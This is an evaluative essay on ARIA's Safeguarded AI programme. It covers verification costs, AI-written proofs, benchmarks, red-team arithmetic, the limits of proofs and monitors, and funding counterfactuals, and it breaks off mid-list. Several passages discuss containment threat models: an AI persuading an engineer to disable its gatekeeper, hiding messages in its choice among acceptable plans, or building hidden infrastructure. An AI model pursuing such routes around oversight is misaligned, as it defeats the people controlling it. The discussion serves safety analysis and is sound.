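ARIA's figure for the seL4 kernel is 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or 344 lines per person-year. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also counts 9,300 lines (8,700 of C and 600 of assembly), but the original proof covered only 7,500 of them because it left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the system. The group puts the total effort, including design and documentation, at about 25 person-years. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives 20 person-years for the proof alone,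 which ran to 200,000 lines.

About nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the developers thought that a second kernel of the same kind would take six. The rate therefore depends a good deal on what the total includes:

| Work included | Person-years | Verified lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Design, documentation, code and proof | 25 | 300 |
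| Proof, with new tools | 20 | 375 |
| Proof, without the tools | 11 | 680 |
| Proof of a second, similar kernel (estimate) | 6 | 1,250 |

The other standard example is CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. ARIA says it took roughly 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. Leroy's original paper, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives 42,000 lines and about three person-years. Both are right, because the project kept growing. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports 50,000 lines and four person-years, and by 2018 the totals had reached ARIA's figures, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

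However, these totals include the compiler as well as the proof, since Leroy wrote both in Coq (now called Rocq), which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the original version, the compiler made up 14 per cent of the lines, definitions of the programming languages involved made up 10 per cent, and the proof made up 76 per cent. That makes about 5,900 lines of compiler in three person-years, or nearly 2,000 a year, about five times seL4's rate of 375.

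Leroy's team was not necessarily five times as good. Programs written in Coq's own language are much easier to reason about than programs in C, so their line counts aren't directly comparable. Leroy also avoided some of the hardest proofs. For example, CompCert assigns variables to processor registers with an unverified algorithm, then checks the result with a small verified program. ARIA's gatekeeper similarly separates finding an answer from checking it. Costs per line are most useful for comparing similar software, with similar specifications, at different times.

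### What they cost now

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the output.

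The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. These tests try only a sample of the possible inputs, while Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for 239 of the tests' entry points into the libraries, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed.

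The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so 180 million lines would have taken it 18,000 person-years. This mostly shows that lines of proof are a bad measure of progress, because a longer proof of the same result is no better and AI models can easily produce one.

The property is also much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, while a library could pass Claude's test and still return the wrong answer every time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Removing crashes from widely used libraries is still very valuable, but comparing its cost per line with seL4's would make little sense.

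The compression library zlib shows how claims about similar software can differ in strength. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, describes how the organisation that develops Lean, another proof assistant, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. This proof is more informative for anyone exchanging files, because other software depends on that standard.

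Evidence on money is patchier. Category Labs, a blockchain company, spent four person-weeks on one proof in July 2025 and now expects that AI agents could do more than 95 per cent of such work. But some attempts go badly. The developer of Fiducia, a programming language, ran Claude on a proof for four days, which cost about $3,000 and took more than 3,000 rounds of correction, and five lemmas (intermediate steps) were still unproved. People are more likely to publish a success than a failure, so an evaluator should ask for total spending, including failed attempts. If ten attempts cost $3,000 each and four succeed, each completed proof costs $7,500 on average.

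Measuring productivity in lines per person-year also leaves out spending on computing. ARIA's cybersecurity call expects teams of two to four people, with each team spending up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week sprint. Three people working for eight weeks supply just under half a person-year, enough to verify about 170 lines at seL4's rate of 375 lines per person-year. A team that verified 500 lines would look three times as productive. But if each person costs £150,000 a year and the team spends the full £200,000 on computing, the sprint costs about £270,000. That would pay for 1.8 person-years of work, enough to verify 675 lines at seL4's rate, so the team would have verified fewer lines for the money.

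Making proofs easier to write also removes only part of the work of verification. In CompCert, 76 per cent of the lines were proof. If the effort divided in the same way, and AI cut the proof effort by a factor of 100, the project would still take 0.24 + 0.76/100, or about 25 per cent, of the original effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this sort of expertise, but the CompCert arithmetic supports their argument.

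### Benchmarks

A benchmark at least gives everybody the same tasks. The 2025 "vericoding" test consists of 12,504 specifications. For each, an AI model must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and software then checks the proof. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The gap between Dafny and Lean probably exists partly because Dafny's built-in prover fills in steps that a Lean proof often has to spell out.

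These scores are too old to serve as an estimate of what AI can do now. Scores on other tests are much higher. The company Logical Intelligence reports that its prover, Aleph, scored 99.4 per cent on PutnamBench, a set of university mathematics competition problems. A test with scores that high has little room left to show further progress.

Even a perfect score on vericoding would not show that AI can do all the work of verifying real software. Each task comes with a specification, which somebody has to write in a real project. The tasks are also separate, while real software consists of parts that depend on each other. If a system has 50 parts and AI can verify 82 per cent of them, people have to finish the other nine, which will tend to be the hardest and could easily take up most of the budget.

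For a benchmark to remain informative, a programme should keep some tasks private, fix the budget for each attempt, and report the cost per solved task alongside the score. The benchmark should also include tasks taken from working software, with the surrounding code left in.

### Why mathematics is ahead

Mathematics provides striking evidence on the speed of proof. In September 2026 Anthropic completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to do a job that people had expected to take years. Claude's version of the 129-page human proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

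This does not require a large company either. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, set Claude to work on a recent result in financial mathematics over a summer holiday, using a subscription that anyone can buy. The proof took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. Traytel, a specialist in proof assistants, admits to being "quite clueless" about the mathematics and mostly encouraged Claude to continue.

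Finding a proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle when the statement is clear and true. But deployed software differs from mathematics in several ways.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the one-sentence claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. Mathematicians agreed on that statement centuries ago, so they can easily check that the Lean version expresses it. A formal specification of SSH is harder to check, because the rules for SSH fill several long documents and the security properties that matter may not be in any of them.

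Claude also had a human proof to follow. Software rarely comes with one, and the claim that it works is often false. Tests and early use of seL4 had found 16 defects in its C code before the proof work on that code properly began. The proof work then found another 144, and somebody had to fix these before the theorem was true.

Finally, unlike a theorem, software gets updated after it has been verified. It also has to run fast enough to be useful, and it can fail if the processor is faulty.

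In both fields, someone has to look carefully at what the computer has accepted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. It argues that such code is an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement. Lean's results are still useful, but the bug is a good reason to run important proofs through a second checker.

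### Scope and scale

ARIA measures its ambitions on two axes, which Ammann's plan calls "scope" and "scale". Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify. It starts with discrete programs, which move from one definite state to the next, and extends to programs that run many processes at once, systems that involve chance, and physical systems whose behaviour depends on electronics, the weather or a neural network. Scale is how close the verified product is to real use. It runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas, through components and subsystems, to codebases that engineers maintain and that survive changes and attacks.

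The distinction is helpful because recent results have increased the scale of verification faster than its scope. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries are a big advance in scale, since people already use those libraries. The scope of proofs now includes some concurrent systems, such as xv6, a small teaching operating system, running on eight processor cores. But none of the results above involves a physical process or a neural network, so they are weak evidence that anybody could verify the power-grid controller described earlier.

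Neither axis has units, and ARIA intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious, so it is easy to claim progress afterwards on whichever axis advanced. An outsider can prevent this by naming in advance a system to be verified at each step. One step on the scope axis, for example, might be a proof about a neural controller for a single battery, using a model of the battery that its manufacturer accepts.

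The share of a codebase that has proofs is another measure of scale, but it has the same weakness as cost per line. In a contest to verify Rust's standard library, the number of hand-written contracts (specifications for individual functions) stopped growing around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that a tool called Autoharness then began generating checks for every eligible function automatically, and coverage rose about tenfold. This is progress, but a tool that works only from the code cannot determine what each function is meant to do, so ten functions with automatic checks may be worth less than one with a good contract.

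### Upkeep and trust

Maintained code is at the far end of the scale axis, and seL4's developers recorded how much work maintenance took. One simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. A change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on.

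The effort a change takes therefore depends much more on what else it affects than on how many lines it alters. An average over easy changes would be misleading, so the milestone suggested earlier for SSH has an outsider choose the new feature. AI may have made upkeep far cheaper, since an agent can repair a broken proof overnight. Recording the time and money that each update takes, including updates that force the team to drop a guarantee, would show whether it has.

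Evaluators should also record how much of a system a proof assumes to work correctly. The first proof of the seL4 microkernel assumed that the compiler worked. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary code matches its C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. ARIA wants its teams to extend proofs to compiled code and towards the hardware, because attackers can target any layer below the one a proof covers.

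Claude's proofs about open-source libraries already apply to compiled code. The code is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and the proofs assume a model of a RISC-V machine running Linux. Most servers and phones use other processor designs, so the proofs do not directly cover the copies of these libraries installed on those devices.

A list describes the trusted computing base better than a number such as its lines of code, because a single wrong assumption about a processor can matter more than 10,000 lines of well-tested compiler. The Ethereum Foundation's account of a proof involving RISC-V is a good model. Its list includes the official description of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, anything that happens to the code after that, and the theorem statements themselves.

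### Attack as a measure

A red team can test that list of assumptions behind the proof. ARIA's cybersecurity projects run in eight-week cycles. For the first six weeks, each "blue team" builds and verifies a component while the red team has full viewing access. The red team then attacks the component for one week and reports what it tried, with enough detail to reproduce any successful attack. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and chooses its next target.

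The viewing access is a strength, as is the rule that no organisation can serve on both sides. The attackers' budget is less generous. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so with four blue teams, £2–3 million has to fund about 28 attacks, at roughly £70,000 to £110,000 each. A blue team with £2.5–3.5 million has about £360,000 to £500,000 per cycle. This imbalance may be acceptable because an attacker needs to find only one hole, but real attackers can keep trying for longer than a week.

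A clean report is worth only as much as the attack behind it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a component has an exploitable hole, and that a red team would find an existing hole with probability d. If the team finds nothing, the chance that there is a hole falls to (1 − d)/(2 − d). With some invented values for d:

| Attack | Chance of finding an existing hole | Chance of a hole after a clean report |
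|---|---|---|
| Weak team, one week | 5% | 49% |
| Strong team, one week | 20% | 44% |
| Strong team, six weeks | 74% | 21% |
| Strong team, six weeks, with the source code | 95% | 5% |

The third row assumes a 20 per cent chance of success each week, so d is 1 − 0.8⁶. The weak team's report of "no successful attacks" is almost worthless, though it would read much like the others. The last row is closest to the HACMS tests.

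The date matters too, because AI attackers are improving fast. ARIA's call, published in May 2026, already listed several finds by Anthropic's models. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine remotely. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. None of this software was verified, so the finds are weaker evidence about how well a verified component would resist attack.

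Still, a component that survived attack before such models existed may have faced a much weaker attack than it would today. ARIA's design does little about this by itself, since the red team may never attack an old target again. It would be sensible to attack every component again in November 2027, using the best models then available.

### A record for one component

An evaluator could fill in the table below for any verified component. The last column does so for CompCert, as Leroy first described it.

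| Item | What to record | Example: CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Name, size and the exact version that the proof covers | Compiler from a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly code, about 5,900 lines |
| Property | What the proof guarantees, in one plain sentence | If the source program cannot go wrong, the compiled program behaves in the same way |
| Useless program that would also pass | Any that comes to mind, and the extra test that rules it out | A compiler that rejects every program; tests on real programs rule it out |
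| Checking | Who has rerun the proof, with which checker, and any unproved steps | Coq; anyone can rerun it, as the code and proofs are public |
| Trusted computing base | Everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold | The definitions of both languages, the parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn Coq code into a running program, Coq itself and the hardware |
| Scope | Discrete or physical, with or without chance, concurrency and neural parts | Discrete and deterministic |
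| Scale | Toy, component, subsystem or maintained codebase | Component |
| Labour | Person-years, including specification and review | About 3 |
| Computing | Total spending on AI, including failed attempts | None, as people wrote the proof |
| Running cost | Speed and memory use, compared with the software it would replace | Compiled programs run 7–12% slower than with the standard compiler, GCC, at its first two optimisation levels |
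| Upkeep | Time and money to restore the proof after each recent change, and who pays | Total effort had reached 6 person-years by 2018, including new features |
| Threat model | Which attackers the proof considers, and what they can do | None; the aim was to prevent compiler errors |
| Red team | Who attacked, when, with which AI models, for how long, with what access and budget, and what they found | None reported |

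## How far does a proof go toward a safe AI system?

An evaluator could fill in every row of that record and still not know whether an AI system is safe. People use "safe" for at least three claims, and each is much harder to support than the one before. For an AI that runs a power grid, they might be:

- Correct software: the program that checks proof certificates does exactly what its specification requires.
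- A safe plan: if the grid behaves as the world model allows, discharging this battery keeps the frequency within its permitted band.
- A safe system: the AI does no serious harm by any route, including routes nobody has modelled, such as talking an engineer into switching the gatekeeper off.

Software can be proven correct and still carry out a bad plan. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Before the rover landed in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50 per cent to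 about 40.

ARIA's £20m cybersecurity call pays for correct software. The mathematicians designing modelling languages for Safeguarded AI are doing groundwork for proofs about plans. Ammann's revision of Dalrymple's plan lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but leaves open whether ARIA will hold another funding round for applications in 2027. No part of the programme sets out to prove that a general AI system is safe in the world. Even ARIA's original aim, since dropped, was only to contain such systems behind gatekeepers. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as safety engineering and containment, not as a way to give an AI good goals.

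### One in a million, if the model is right

Suppose a proof shows that the grid controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a serious blackout, provided the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two numbers. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

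P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The proof limits only P(X given A). If the model is wrong, the proof offers no protection, so anyone who wants a firm upper limit has to assume that the blackout happens:

P(X) ≤ 0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. If the team spent another year lowering that figure to one in a billion, the overall bound would fall from 1.0001 per cent to 1.0000 per cent.

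This is an upper bound, because many modelling errors would never cause a blackout. If only one serious error in a hundred did, the risk would be about one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues give a similar example, in which a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million.

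Retractions in biomedical journals offer one check on the guess that a model has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Biomedical papers are only a rough guide to models of power grids, but it would be surprising if early world models for AI were much more reliable than published research.

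They also break a sound argument into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model based on that theory, and correct calculations. Suppose the chances of these are 99.9, 99 and 99 per cent. Multiplying them gives a 97.9 per cent chance that all three hold, which leaves a 2.1 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. A machine-checked proof makes the calculations almost certain to be right, which cuts the chance of a flaw to about 1.1 per cent. That is a real gain, because such errors do happen in practice. In studies, hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. But the remaining 1.1 per cent comes from the theory and the model, and a better proof does not reduce it.

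### Lowering the other number

An engineer can make the model less likely to be wrong, or make a wrong model less likely to cause harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the model deliberately conservative so that it is less likely to be wrong. A model that predicts a temperature of 43.7 degrees will usually be wrong, but one that predicts "below 50" can be right every time. Similarly, their model would list everything a person might do, without attaching probabilities, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case.

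A cautious model can rule out almost everything a system might do. Suppose a self-driving car must avoid every place a pedestrian could reach in the next two seconds. If the model sets a pedestrian's top speed at 10 metres a second, about as fast as a top sprinter, the car has to stay 20 metres away from everybody and can hardly enter a town. At 3 metres a second, the distance is a more practical 6 metres, but the model is wrong whenever someone runs faster than that.

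In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues consider a different kind of caution, in which a system keeps many theories of how the world works and judges each action by the theory that predicts the most harm. Suppose three plausible theories put the risk of an action at 0.1, 0.3 and 4 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. The system rejects the action, even if the third theory is the least likely. This protects against choosing the wrong theory only if the right one is on the list.

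A second, independent argument also helps. If two safety arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 per cent. In practice, two models of the same grid will probably share data and assumptions. If there is a 0.2 per cent chance of a mistake common to both, the chance that both are flawed is at least 0.2 per cent, however many checks the engineers add to the parts that aren't shared.

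Run-time monitoring can reduce the harm that a wrong model causes. A monitor compares the real grid with the model's predictions and switches control to a backup when they diverge. If it caught nine out of ten dangerous errors in time, and the backup always worked, the overall bound would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A proof limits the risk only when the model is right, so monitoring is still useful for limiting the risk when the model is wrong. A commenter on Ammann's reply to critics calls monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This undervalues monitoring, but the commenter is correct that a proof combined with monitoring is not what most people would call a guarantee.

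A proof that falls short of guaranteeing safety may still be well worth having. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade, without anyone having to prove that a bridge could not fall.

Guarantees are easier to obtain for shorter periods. If a model takes one step a minute and is to have at most a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, its error rate must be no more than about one in 52 million per step. For the same chance over an hour, one in 6,000 is enough. However, a grid runs for 8,760 hours a year, so hourly proofs reduce the yearly risk only if something useful happens between them, such as a correction to the model.

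Ammann's answer is a design called the "black-box simplex architecture", which, like the gatekeeper, keeps a backup controller in reserve. The verifier only has to show that, a couple of steps ahead, the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than that the main controller will always be safe. This is a good answer for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already know how to build a dependable controller. It does not help if no safe fallback exists.

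### Which objections survive

Dickson's most striking objection is to the suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues that a verified system could screen DNA orders and reject those that might be used to cause harm. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a person has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

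Ammann replies that the screener can check something narrower, which is whether the virus could enter a human cell. A virus has to do this to infect anyone. The screener could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the order if any pair might let the virus in. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

Her reply removes the need to simulate whole bodies, but the model of how proteins interact could still be wrong, and some dangerous DNA codes for a toxin and never needs to enter a cell. Building a machine that provably will not make any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens seems achievable, but proving that a new sequence is harmless does not, at least until biologists know far more.

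Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions. Google's researchers needed several years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a conservative model does not need complete data, which is true for many machines. An operator who knows only that a battery is between 40 and 60 per cent full can still approve a plan that works anywhere in that range. But when the outcome depends on the details of a living thing, a safe range will usually be too wide to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

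Physical systems also drift as batteries age, sensors lose accuracy, and people change their habits around a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Monitoring is a fairly good defence against slow changes in whatever the sensors measure, since engineers have time to update the model. It is much weaker against a sudden change or an attacker who knows what the monitor checks.

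The hardest objection to answer is the one about people. Ammann wants guaranteed-safe methods to handle AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on her reply asks how anyone could model that conservatively. If the model allows that a persuaded operator might do anything, no plan will pass, but if it assumes that operators cannot be persuaded, it leaves out the danger.

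Ammann's best answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If the AI has to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only give that answer or decline. It therefore conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves no room for a hidden message. If 1,024 plans would be acceptable, its choice among them could convey up to ten bits. The restriction is clever and suits problems with one right answer. But she agrees that guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals decide. Her defence of restricted domains is sound, but keeping to those domains means giving up a large share of what people want AI for.

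An AI can cause harm through other people's computers. In the comments on Dickson's essay, a supporter of verified code points out that a programmer can prove that a program always behaves as intended, but nobody can write down, let alone prove, that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the other side of the world. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, says in the same discussion that his priority is protecting the infrastructure. If the server has no such bug, what the AI sends matters less. This is probably the best safety argument for ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, but it is only a partial defence. Another commenter suggests that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

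Dickson predicted that AI would speed up proofs but would not help much with models and specifications until it was too late to matter. Claude's proofs in 2026 support the first part of this prediction. The part about models and specifications is still open, because none of those proofs required anyone to model a physical system.

### Proving the wrong thing

Even with a perfect model, a proof is no better than its specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". For example, if asked to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, most AI models would return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once would expect 1, 3, 4. A program that produces either result could be proved correct against a specification that matches it.

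Experts miss such gaps too. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

Lahiri and his colleagues found the error with an automated test that uses examples with known answers, such as 2, 3 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. A good specification should accept each right answer and reject altered versions of it. This one accepts the right answer but also accepts an empty list. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different outputs, then asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they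 judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

These methods should help ARIA's software teams, and evaluators could ask for the results. But they all depend on somebody recognising the right answer. As Lahiri says, only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. That takes a few seconds for a list of numbers, but for a grid controller someone has to decide whether it may black out one town to save a region, and the town's residents may disagree with the operator.

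A powerful AI makes this worse, because it searches for the best way to satisfy whatever the specification says. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. They offer several remedies:

- Specify which outcomes are off limits, and do not try to capture everything people want.
- Write the specification for the whole system. "The car does not hit anyone" is easier to state than "the camera recognises every pedestrian".
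- Use AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree, much as TiCoder does for programs.

The remedies work well when engineers already agree on which outcomes are dangerous, as they do for grid frequency or collisions, but they help much less with defining a word like "harm". Because people still have to audit specifications, a programme that reports how many proofs its teams have completed should also report how many errors those audits found.

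### Opening the network or checking its answers

A gatekeeper checks each answer a neural network gives but doesn't show how the network works. The alternative is to prove a fact about the network that holds for every input in some range.

An annual contest shows how far proofs about networks have got. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. For each problem, a tool has to prove a property or find an input that violates it. These are some of the networks:

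| Network | Task | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Recognise objects in photographs | 138 million | Small changes to some or all of the pixels do not change the answer |
| Power-flow networks | Predict efficient settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | A small change in demand does not break the grid's physical limits by more than a set amount |
| Two small vision transformers | Recognise objects in tiny images | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the answer |
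| Drone controller | Keep a simulated drone stable | 275 | The value of a Lyapunov function shows that the drone is stable |

The largest network in the contest, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, so no tool could have verified a larger one there. A language model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large, and it would be a transformer, a type of network that is harder to verify. The team behind one of the competing tools supplied the contest's vision transformers and kept them to two or three layers because of this difficulty. These transformers classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

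The properties proved are also modest. A proof that a network will still label a photograph "dog" after tiny changes to the image does not show that "dog" was the right label. The drone problem comes closer to a safety claim, but its model of how the drone flies is a small neural network that approximates the real physics. The proof applies to that model, which could still be wrong about the real drone.

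AI may speed this work up. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest, was built mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 over two months, under human direction. But Ladner and colleagues still call verifying neural networks an open problem. The tools can also be wrong, which is why the contest gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Errors arise partly because many tools analyse networks as if their arithmetic were exact, while real networks round their numbers.

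Max Tegmark, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a way round the size problem in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers the code, which can then replace the network. This worked well for addition, but it is unclear whether anyone can extract readable code from a network that writes essays.

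Some critics think the obstacles are fundamental. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This is a reason not to expect a universal verifier, but it does not rule out verifying particular systems. Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify.

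Checking answers avoids most of these problems, because the size of the network no longer matters. ARIA's gatekeeper would work the same way for a network with 275 parameters or a trillion. But the checker needs a world model and a specification for everything the AI is allowed to do. An AI that only sets the output of batteries has few ways to act, and engineers can put a checker on each of them. An AI agent with a web browser and an email account can affect the world through any message it sends, and nobody knows how to write the specification for most of those messages.

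## How much credit does a programme deserve, and how should spillovers be counted?

Suppose Safeguarded AI pays for a verified battery controller and a grid operator installs it. The programme deserves credit only for the difference between this outcome and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. If the operator would have bought an equally good controller from someone else a month later, the programme deserves credit only for the operator getting one a month sooner.

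Nobody can observe what would have happened without a programme, so evaluators compare the people or companies it funded with similar ones it did not fund. Much of the disagreement is about which ones are similar enough.

### Start-ups with and without ARPA-E

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, published in Nature Energy in 2020, followed 25 start-ups that received ARPA-E money in 2010. Their data cover 1,287 American clean-technology companies, all founded between 2005 and 2010. They compared ARPA-E's start-ups with three other groups:

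- applicants that ARPA-E rejected but publicly "encouraged", which suggests that they came close to winning
- start-ups that had money from EERE, an older energy office in the same department
- all the other clean-technology start-ups in the data.

After adjusting only for age and sector, Goldstein and colleagues found that ARPA-E's start-ups filed about four times as many successful patent applications between 2011 and 2014 as the other start-ups. But more than half of ARPA-E's start-ups already had a patent before the award, and more than half had venture capital. Adjusting for these too reduced the ratio to about two (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 3.2, among 238 closely matched companies), so much of the apparent advantage predated ARPA-E's funding.

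The business results were less impressive. ARPA-E's start-ups were not detectably more likely than the others to survive until 2019, or to be bought or go public, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. However, the interval for venture capital runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount similar companies raised. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a large effect, and Goldstein and colleagues call the result tentative.

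ARPA-E looks much better when its companies are compared with rejected applicants, which raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of the other start-ups. ARPA-E's money may have caused this difference, since investors tend to avoid the risky projects its applicants propose. Or its directors may have picked applicants that would have done well anyway. Goldstein and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because ARPA-E did not choose its winners at random.

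ARPA-E objected that the study had left out companies that grew from university projects. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020), ARPA-E gave the example of QuantumScape, a battery company that came out of ARPA-E research at Stanford and was about to go public at a valuation of $3.3 billion. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, also found $230 million of venture capital that the study had missed. He said adding this and the money raised by five spin-offs would nearly double the study's total of $984 million. Goldstein replied that her team had included only companies that existed at the time of the award, to compare "apples to apples".

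Goldstein correctly answers the question she asked, whether an award helps an existing start-up. ARPA-E is right that this question leaves out much of the agency's work. But a comparison that included QuantumScape in ARPA-E's total would be fair only if it also included the companies that grew from other funders' university projects.

Danielson calculated that three companies with ARPA-E backing were worth $8.5 billion, about 2.5 times everything the agency had spent, and loosely described this as a 19 per cent annual return for taxpayers. This gives ARPA-E all the credit and none to its fellow investors, which included Danielson's own firm, a backer of QuantumScape. If ARPA-E deserved a tenth of the credit, it could claim $850 million, or about a quarter of its spending. The companies' shares also belong to investors, not to taxpayers.

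### Just above and just below the line

The economist Sabrina Howell found a comparison that is closer to an experiment. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) awards grants through competitions. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, explains how the Department of Energy picks the winners:

1. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, of which there are 11 on average.
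2. They send the list to a separate office, which decides how many grants to award. The average is 1.7.
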